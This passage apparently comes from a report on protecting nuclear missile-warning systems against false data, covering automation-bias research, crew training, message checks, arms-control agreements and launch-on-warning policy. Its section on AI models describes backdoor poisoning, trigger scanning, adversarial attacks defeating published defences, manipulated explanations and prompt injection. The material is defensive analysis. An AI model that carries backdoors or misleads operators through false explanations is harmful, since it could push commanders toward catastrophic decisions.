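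The same reasoning could lead crews to dismiss a real attack. An enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres, or with one high-altitude explosion to disable electronics. If it knew that crews dismissed small attacks as illogical, it could deliberately start with a small one.

Podvig regards the inference that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles as the least one should expect from a human operator, and writes that having people there "won't really help you" if they cannot make it. That is a fair test of how a crew handles a fault, but a crew facing a forger would depend much more on evidence from outside the computer, like that from Petrov's support operators.

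### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. It can lead people to act on a wrong alert or to do nothing because no alert has sounded. They may fail to look at the contrary evidence or, in more serious cases, know about it and still follow the machine.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can also make "otherwise knowledgeable users" commit obvious errors. Military air defence is one of their three case studies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The accidents began with errors in automatic tracking and identification, and the units' habit of relying on the automatic settings made them worse.

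*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten test rounds, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or fully obscured aircraft.

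In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The organisers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time, but that figure understates how much they relied on the advice. If the advice was wrong at random half the time, it would have contradicted a participant's first answer only about half the time. Assuming people rarely switched when the adviser agreed with them, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

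People's reliance on AI did not fall steadily as their knowledge of it increased. With other factors held constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. Confidence in one's own skill also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong followed AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

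Switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because taking advice is sensible for someone who is bad at the task. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would have given 2.5. A better sign of good judgement is whether they switched in the right direction. Among people who had done poorly in practice, those who knew little about AI corrected a mistake in about half of their relevant switches after AI advice, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those who knew the most.

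Professionals can also do badly at their own job. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes an experiment in which radiologists read breast scans with an AI assistant that the researchers had set to give wrong answers on some of them. When the assistant was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80 per cent to about 22 per cent. Experience helped a great deal, but the accuracy of very experienced radiologists still fell from nearly 80 per cent to 45 per cent.

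People may also benefit less than they could from good advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants tried to detect deception with help from an accurate or an inaccurate model. The researchers scored them on a scale where 0.5 is the score expected from guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Model alone | People with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.90 | 0.76 |
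| Inaccurate | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The participants did much better with the good model than with the bad one, but worse than if they had simply accepted its answers. With the bad model, they did little better than guess. They also wrongly rejected some of the model's confident accusations. A report of incoming missiles is a very serious accusation, so a crew might resist it in the same way. That would make them more likely to reject a false report, but also a real one. However, judging whether a person is lying is very different from judging radar tracks.

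An adversary could also manipulate the crew's trust directly. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes attacks on the explanation that accompanies an AI model's answer, which aim to keep people relying on the model when the answer is wrong. An explanation of why a model had classified a plume as a missile would give officers something to check, but a false explanation could make them less likely to check the sensor data.

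### Trusting the machine too little

The cry-wolf effect is the opposite failure, in which repeated false alarms make people ignore a true one. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton tested it in 1995 with students who worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the alarms were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most of the true ones.

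Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) found no sign that frequent false alerts made American air traffic controllers ignore true ones or react to them more slowly. They examined about 500 alerts from actual operations warning that two aircraft might come too close, nearly half of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but they could see the aircraft on their own screens and had often acted before the alert sounded. Access to the underlying data seems to have helped them respond to true alerts despite the false ones, which is further reason to think that a missile-warning crew needs such access.

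A warning crew also has less freedom to ignore an alarm than Bliss's students had. In 1980 the procedures required a conference even for routine events that the officers were sure were harmless. Checklists have the advantage of making people look at an alarm, but they can't ensure that people look carefully. An officer joining the thousandth such call may already have decided how it will end.

Operators can cause deaths by distrusting a machine that correctly reports no threat. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. They class this as algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement.

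Automation bias and the cry-wolf effect could combine in missile warning. In a crew's experience, a quiet display has always been right and an alarm about an attack on its country has always been wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of studies in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A crew might therefore trust the quiet display too much and the alarm too little. Both errors would help an adversary trying to hide a real attack. During a crisis, fear could instead make a crew too ready to believe that an attack is under way, as it seems to have done aboard the *Vincennes*.

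### Do the experiments apply to trained crews?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier nine-country survey. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, since many of them will become officers and all of them study military technology and the use of AI.

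The authors acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets they invited completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually interested or careful. The cadets also took the test nearly two years or more after the public did, and AI tools became much more familiar in that period. Finally, cadets are students with no experience of working a night shift at a warning centre.

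The task differs from missile warning in ways that could make errors either easier or harder to catch. Warning officers have minutes instead of seconds, can telephone the sensor site and work with several command posts, all of which should help them catch errors. But the participants knew that enemy aircraft were common in the game, whereas a warning crew may serve for decades without seeing an attack. The participants also received wrong advice at random, while a skilled adversary would choose the moment and the error most likely to convince the crew.

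We therefore cannot estimate from these experiments how often a warning crew would believe false data. They do give good reason to reject the idea that expertise alone protects people from being misled. The strongest evidence comes from the radiologists, who followed wrong advice even though they were doing familiar work. The results for the air traffic controllers are encouraging, but the controllers could see for themselves what the alert was about.

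### Training crews to expect deception

Cautioning crews about deception could make them better at recognising false data, or it could just make them less likely to believe any warning, real or false. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose a crew scores each warning by how convincing it is. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 for false warnings and 2 for real ones, and the crew believes any warning that scores above 1.

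| Crew | Believes a real warning | Believes a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84% | 16% |
| More suspicious, with no better way to check | 50% | 2% |
| With a better way to check | 93% | 7% |

In the second row, training has only made the crew raise its standard from 1 to 2. It now rejects nearly all false warnings, but also half of the real ones. In the third row, the crew has learned a new check that raises the average score of real warnings to 3, and it believes any warning that scores above 1.5. It makes fewer errors of both kinds than in the first row.

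A lecture on enemy tricks is likely to produce the second crew, while practice in comparing a display with the raw sensor data is more likely to produce the third. Petrov fits the third kind. Years of work on Oko's software had taught him how its alerts normally behaved and how the system could fail, so he needed no theory about an enemy hacker to doubt an alert.

Even a crew that recognises false data may blame an enemy for an ordinary fault. The public record contains many faults but no known case of deliberate injection, which suggests that blaming an enemy would nearly always be wrong.

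## What can protect a warning system against false data?

The United States built most of its publicly known defences against false data after the faults of 1979 and 1980. A check that catches nearly every accidental error may be useless against someone who knows how it works. Many defences also take time or make a real attack easier to miss.

### The repairs of 1980 and 1981

The most expensive repair was a separate test site. A March 1980 letter from General Hartinger, published by the National Security Archive, listed it among the work still to do. The site opened in Colorado Springs that September and cost $16 million, according to GAO. Its computers did the same work as those in NORAD's underground headquarters but had no electrical or physical connection to them. This kept test scenarios run there from reaching the live displays, as one had in November 1979. But the site existed to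 develop software for the live system, so someone who altered a program there might still get it installed.

NORAD also stopped sending line checks in the format of an attack warning. The new checks reported only the condition of the line and had no field for a number of missiles. Any message that gave missile numbers set off an alarm at NORAD, and no warning could go out until NORAD's commander released it. These changes would probably have contained the chip fault of June 1980. They offer little protection against false data that NORAD's own officers believe, and they add a human step to every true warning.

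Hart and Goldwater list two error checks that NORAD added to its messages. The simpler one uses a parity bit, an extra 0 or 1 that makes the number of 1s in a group even. If a chip turned a 0 (0000 in the usual binary code) into a 2 (0010) after the sender had added the parity bit, the number of 1s would become odd and the receiver would notice. But 6 (0110) and 9 (1001) each have an even number of 1s, so a parity bit on each digit would have missed the false reports of 6 missiles on 6 June and 9,000 on 28 May.

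A cyclic redundancy check detects random errors in a message. The sender treats the message as one long number, divides it by a fixed number using a special arithmetic, and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and compares the results. With a 16-bit remainder, the check misses only about one random error in 65,000. It does not stop forgery, because anyone who knows the method can calculate the right remainder for a false message.

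The Joint Chiefs of Staff made the most important change to the rules. In procedures issued on 12 and 27 June 1980, they told commanders not to move forces or raise their readiness in response to a reported threat unless direct sensor data confirmed it. This rule protects against false data that enter after the sensors, as happened in 1979 and 1980, but not against someone who deceives the sensors.

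The order adds little delay when the direct data are on the next screen. If the direct feed has failed, however, it could prevent the bombers from escaping, and an adversary who wanted to keep them on the ground would need only to cut that feed. Strategic Air Command's own new instruction required the comparison "under most conditions", wording that may have been meant to allow for such a failure.

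Hart and Goldwater also wanted one command to judge whether the country was under attack and another to manage the response. Nobody they spoke to disagreed, though they found little formal study of the question. With the roles separated, an intruder who deceives the responding command must also deceive officers elsewhere who watch different equipment. The two commands also have to confer, which took a long time on 3 June 1980.

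### Releasing and withdrawing a report

Strategic Instruction 534-16, the 2011 procedures that Hayes analyses, sets rules for sending and withdrawing reports. The rules described here apply to theatre warning, which allows more false reports in return for speed.

In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. One person can take both actions, unlike under the two-person rule that governs nuclear weapons. The second action keeps a slip of the hand from releasing a report, but it does not help if the operator believes false data or if an intruder sends the message without the operator. The site commander may drop the second action in a crisis or war, when a mistaken report could do the most harm but a delay could also lead to deaths.

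An operator who has sent a false report must immediately transmit a cancellation and announce it by voice on a conference call. The call provides a second channel, since an intruder in the data network would not necessarily control the telephone. But an adversary hiding a real attack could let the true warning go out and then forge a cancellation. Recipients therefore need to check a cancellation as carefully as an alarm, even though they will want to believe it.

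Voice procedures also have limits. If a participant does not answer the roll call, the caller says "Nothing Heard" and goes on to the next. According to the instruction, some users will probably not respond during real events because they have more urgent work. Crews can also pass some warning data by voice if the data lines or NORAD's computers fail, but this is slower, and people can mishear a report or repeat a false one.

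If a fault keeps producing false reports, the unit sending them must stop and may have to disable its transmission equipment until someone fixes the problem. This rule limits the damage from a malfunction or an intrusion, but an adversary could exploit it by causing enough false reports to make the defenders switch off a working source. The rule's protection depends on having another source for the same region and on someone deciding beforehand how long the crew can do without the first source.

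### Authentication and independent systems

A check on a message can stop a forger only if it depends on something the forger does not know. In a message authentication code, the sender uses a secret key to calculate a short tag from the message, and a receiver with the same key repeats the calculation to verify the tag. If the tag is 128 bits long, each guess by a forger without the key has about one chance in 3 × 10³⁸ of being right. Including the time or a serial number in the calculation also lets the receiver reject a genuine message that an intruder has recorded and sent again.

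Authentication shows that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the message is true. A sensor that detects a decoy will send its report with a valid tag, and so will a processing centre under an intruder's control. Lost or damaged keys can also make a true warning fail the check. The crew would then have to choose between believing an unauthenticated report and ignoring what might be the only warning of an attack.

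Independent equipment makes it harder for one intrusion or fault to affect the whole system. After 6 June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer that used "completely different hardware and software", as Harold Brown told President Carter in the Department of Defense memorandum. The faulty part could not affect the backup, but the switch left NORAD's officers without some of the displays they used to assess an attack in detail.

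Systems that differ may also disagree when nothing is wrong. Bowsher (1985), in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, told Congress that NORAD's computers and those at the other three command posts processed data differently and could reach different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognised the problem in 1980, but about half of the differences remained five years later. Disagreement between command posts helped expose the false data of June 1980, but it is a much weaker sign of trouble if uncompromised systems often disagree.

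Programs written separately may also fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) compared 27 programs that different people had written from the same specification. In a million tests, several programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Two warning programs from different companies therefore give less protection than they would if their failures were independent.

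A further check compares the data with a model of how the physical system should behave. Li and colleagues studied this for nuclear reactors, where existing consistency checks only monitor the readings and can be satisfied by an attacker who has learned the reactor's behaviour. They suggest that keeping the exact check secret could make it effective, but elsewhere they reject relying on secrecy because most breaches involve insiders. Not relying on secrecy seems safer for an early-warning system, which a foreign state may study for years.

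Li and colleagues expect active checks to work better. The defender makes random changes to commands and readings, too small to affect the reactor, and looks for their traces in the data. An attacker who replays or invents readings would not know which traces to include. The results of this feasibility study came from simulations.

Once a missile's engines stop, gravity largely determines its path, so warning software can reject a track that no real missile could fly. However, a competent forger can calculate a track that passes this check. Defenders cannot make small changes to an enemy missile's flight to test their sensors, as they can with a reactor, but they can vary their own radar signal unpredictably and reject echoes that do not match it. This would make it harder to imitate echoes from outside the system, but it would not stop an intruder from altering the processed track afterwards.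 Too strict a match could also reject a weak but genuine echo.

### Defences for AI models

Engineers who use a machine-learning model also have to protect its training data. They can start by recording where each item came from. When a sensor site collects a recording, it can calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and sign the hash with a secret key. Engineers can then detect later substitutions and remove everything from a source they stop trusting. They cannot tell from the record whether a rival staged the missile test in the recording. Requiring a record for every item would also exclude old data that lacks one, which is a serious loss when there are few examples of launches.

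A defender who knows the trigger can repair a poisoned model. In a 2025 experiment, Souly and colleagues created a backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents. Training the model on 50 to 100 examples of how to ignore the trigger greatly weakened the backdoor, and 2,000 examples almost removed it. The defender must know the trigger to write these examples.

Finding an unknown trigger is therefore the harder problem. Microsoft researchers reported some progress in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). Poisoned language models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the researchers' scanner tries to extract those examples and reconstruct the trigger from them. The scanner needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a military owner should have, and works best when the trigger always produces much the same output. A backdoor that only makes a plume classifier slightly less likely to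 report one type of missile would be a different and probably harder target.

Adversarial testing means paying people to attack a model before an enemy does. It finds weaknesses, but passing a test proves little unless the attackers had the time and freedom to adapt. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences, mostly for language models. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers, who together defeated every defence it covered. For images, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model that classified 74 per cent of small photographs correctly under a standard attack (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). This was a record at the time, but an error rate of about one in four is far too high for missile warning.

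A few methods offer a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and takes the model's most common answer. Suppose that the noise has standard deviation *σ* and a share *p* of the noisy copies gives that answer. No alteration smaller than

*R* = *σ* × *Φ*⁻¹(*p*)

can change the result. Here *Φ*⁻¹(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

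If *σ* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.9, then *R* is about 0.64. The earlier example changed each pixel of a 10,000-pixel image by 0.02, so the whole alteration has size 2 and falls outside the guarantee. Changing only a 25-pixel plume by the same amount per pixel gives an alteration of size 0.1, which falls inside it. However, the noise may hide a faint plume, which increases the risk of missing an attack. A forger with access to the data could also insert a bright new plume, an alteration too large for the guarantee to cover.

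The most dependable protection is to send sensor data to officers at each command post without passing it through an AI model. They would see this data, raw or simply processed, beside the model's assessment, on equipment that does not depend on the model. Poisoning, adversarial examples and prompt injection could then corrupt the assessment but not the data officers use to check it. False data that entered at the sensor would still reach both displays.

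The path takes work to maintain. Crews must practise reading the data often enough to do it in two or three minutes, and commanders must decide what happens if crews disagree with the model. If the rule is to believe the model until the crew proves it wrong, crews will gradually stop using the second display. If either the crew or the model can raise an alarm, there will be more false alarms. A reasonable compromise would let the model flag an event but require people to confirm it from the sensor data before it could count towards a decision to launch.

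### What rivals have agreed to tell each other

In Washington on 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to tell each other about interference with their warning systems. Negotiators had worked on it alongside the talks on limiting nuclear arms, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two countries also signed an agreement that day to improve their emergency communications link.

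Article 3 of the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War requires each country to notify the other immediately if its warning system detects unidentified objects or if it finds "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities". The duty applies only if the event could create a risk of nuclear war between the two countries. The agreement has no expiry date.

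This wording fits false data injection well, even though it was written before computer hacking was a common worry. It would help most if a third party were responsible. Washington could tell Moscow that someone was tampering with American displays, so that Moscow would know not to read too much into an American alert. Moscow could then deny involvement or check its own system.

However, the accord does not ban interference, and a government has reasons not to report it. A notification would reveal that the system was vulnerable and that the defenders had found the intruder. If the intruder was the other party to the agreement, it would then know to try another way in. Article 3 also lets each country judge whether the risk is serious enough to report.

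Article 4 requires notice of missile launches that go beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other. This probably did not cover the Soviet training launches of March 1980, which landed on Kamchatka but led to a Threat Assessment Conference. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* explains that several early agreements covered some strategic missile launches but not all. The 1988 agreement required at least 24 hours' notice of every such launch, with the planned date, launch area and impact area.

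Advance notice of a missile or rocket launch gives a warning crew an innocent explanation that it can check against the time and place, but only if the notice reaches the crew. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar operators, and the alarm went as far as President Yeltsin. An attacker could also announce a launch to disguise an attack, so a crew should keep watching a missile even if it was announced. The duty to give notice has outlasted other agreements, at least on paper. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, but said it would continue to give notice of launches under the 1988 agreement.

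### Sharing warning data

The United States and Russia have also tried to share warning data directly. Around New Year 2000, when governments feared that computers would misread the date, Russian and American officers monitored missile-warning information together in Colorado Springs. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint centre in Moscow. The two governments argued over taxes and legal liability, their relations later worsened, and the centre never opened.

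A joint centre would be most useful against false data that an outsider had injected into one country's system. Officers from the other country could report that their own satellites had detected nothing, and a third party would find that report hard to fake because it came from a separately built network. The centre would help much less if the reported missiles belonged to the other country, because a government launching a surprise attack would also say that it saw nothing. Each side would also reveal something about what its sensors can detect, and the shared connection could give an intruder another way in.

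As a smaller step, Hayes proposes that nuclear states share their warning procedures, because their officers lack even a common vocabulary for describing an event. This would help rivals interpret each other's alerts without sharing live data. It would also help an adversary design false data that satisfies those procedures, so governments would have to choose what to disclose.

### Proposals to ban interference

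Several analysts want nuclear states to promise not to interfere with one another's command systems. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, proposed in *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit* (2014) that they agree not to intrude into these systems by cyber means. The argument for such a promise is that each government would lose more from a false alarm in its rival's system than it could usually gain from access to that system.

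A ban on hacking warning systems would be hard to verify, because nobody can inspect a rival's hacking tools or easily tell spying from preparation for sabotage. A ban on spying would be clearer than a ban on sabotage, but governments would find it harder to accept because they want to know how their rivals' nuclear forces work. They might also refuse to extend a ban to satellites and command centres that support conventional war. Secret access to a rival's system is most valuable to a government that expects to be losing a war, which may also be when it is least likely to keep its promise.

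A promise would still make some difference, because it would give officials a reason to refuse a risky operation in peacetime and make a discovered intrusion a clear violation rather than ordinary espionage. New START contained a narrower rule against interfering with the satellites and other means each country used to verify the treaty. This rule arguably gave warning satellites some protection, since they observe missile tests. The treaty expired in February 2026, as Fujimoto and Benz note in their review of arms control, and any such protection ended with it.

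Less formal measures are easier to start. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports proposals from a workshop that OpenAI and a Berkeley research group organised, including crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents and testing models together. Such measures can begin between two governments and grow later. For warning systems, sharing information about incidents has the same weakness as Article 3, because describing a successful attack may teach others to repeat it.

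### Pledges of human control

Governments have also made promises about the role of people in nuclear decisions. The main American, Chinese and United Nations texts cover different parts of the process.

| Text | What it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human role in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Policy of an earlier administration; does not bind its successors |
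| Biden and Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement with no means of checking |
| US defence authorisation law, December 2024 | AI must not weaken nuclear safeguards, including checks on orders and human action in carrying them out | Statement of national policy |
| UN General Assembly resolution, late 2025 | Human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI | Recommendation; the United States and Russia voted against it |

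The word "informing" in the 2022 review matters most for false data, because warnings inform the president. The 2024 law deals mainly with outgoing orders rather than incoming reports. The UN resolution covers the whole command system and urges nuclear states to publish their policies, but the two countries with the most warheads rejected it.

Even the broadest pledge protects only against a machine launching weapons by itself. A person could still launch them because a machine falsely showed incoming missiles. A more useful pledge would ensure that the people deciding whether to launch could see evidence that had not passed through an AI model.

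It would also be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors once measured the neutrons from warheads to distinguish two Soviet missiles that looked identical. They argue that no comparable measurement exists for an AI system, because methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet give conclusive results. A government could show inspectors a separate sensor display, but could not prove that officers would use it in a crisis.

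### Ending launch on warning

A country that gave up launch on warning could wait to see whether any missiles landed, so false warning data alone could not provoke a launch. An adversary would also gain less by hiding an attack from the missile force, which would no longer plan to launch its missiles before they were hit. Bomber crews, command aircraft and leaders would still need warning to survive, so an adversary could still gain by delaying it.

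Americans have long argued about whether to launch on warning. A Strategic Air Command history from 1968, quoted by the National Security Archive, suggested that firing on warning was "the best military answer" to submarine-launched missiles that might prevent a later launch. A critique from the Carter years accepted that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but argued that policy should not force him to. As a candidate, George W. Bush warned that keeping so many weapons on high alert might create "unacceptable risks of accidental or unauthorized launch". Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack. Neither changed the posture in office, and the Archive suggests this may have been to avoid a conflict with the Pentagon.

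The main argument for keeping the option is that giving it up would put the United States' roughly 400 land-based missiles at greater risk. An attacker who no longer had to allow for their launch could plan to destroy most of them in their silos. The country would lose the deterrent effect that Harold Brown valued in exchange for a lower risk of launching by mistake.

The choice depends on how bad a mistaken launch would be compared with losing the missiles. Suppose that launching in time during a real attack would save something worth *S*, that launching on a false warning would cost *C*, and that *q* is the probability that the warning is real. Launching is the better choice only if *q* × *S* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*, which means

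*q* > *C* / (*S* + *C*).

If a mistaken launch is 100 times as bad as losing the missiles, leaders would need to be more than 99 per cent sure that an attack was real before launching. In the earlier example with two sensors and a possible forger, an alarm from both sensors in quiet times meant an 8 per cent chance of a real attack. In a crisis, the chance was just under 99 per cent if forgery had become no more likely, and about 9 per cent if it had become more likely too. Leaders who thought a mistaken launch only ten times as bad would need to be 91 per cent sure, so whether they launched in a crisis would depend on their guess about the chance of forgery.

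If American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos, as Odom objected, *S* is smaller and the required certainty is greater. Submarines that could retaliate later have the same effect. Peter Huessy, writing in Warrior Maven, rejects the claim that land-based missiles are on a "hair trigger", partly because only the president can order their launch. That is a good answer to fears of an unauthorised launch, but not to the danger that false data might mislead the president.

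A president could end launch on warning by changing war plans and training, without altering any missiles. That would be quick and cheap, but a rival could not verify it, and a later president could reverse it in a crisis. Physical changes that delay a launch are easier to see. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took U.S. bombers off alert, along with 450 Minuteman II missiles that were already due for retirement. If both sides had made such changes, each might hurry to undo them in a crisis for fear that the other would finish first. False data showing that a rival had begun to do so could lead the other side to do the same.

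A change in American launch policy would not determine Russia's. The Archive reads President Putin's remarks in October 2018 as strongly suggesting that Russia plans to strike back on warning. An adversary who could no longer hope to provoke an American launch with false data could still try to deceive Moscow.
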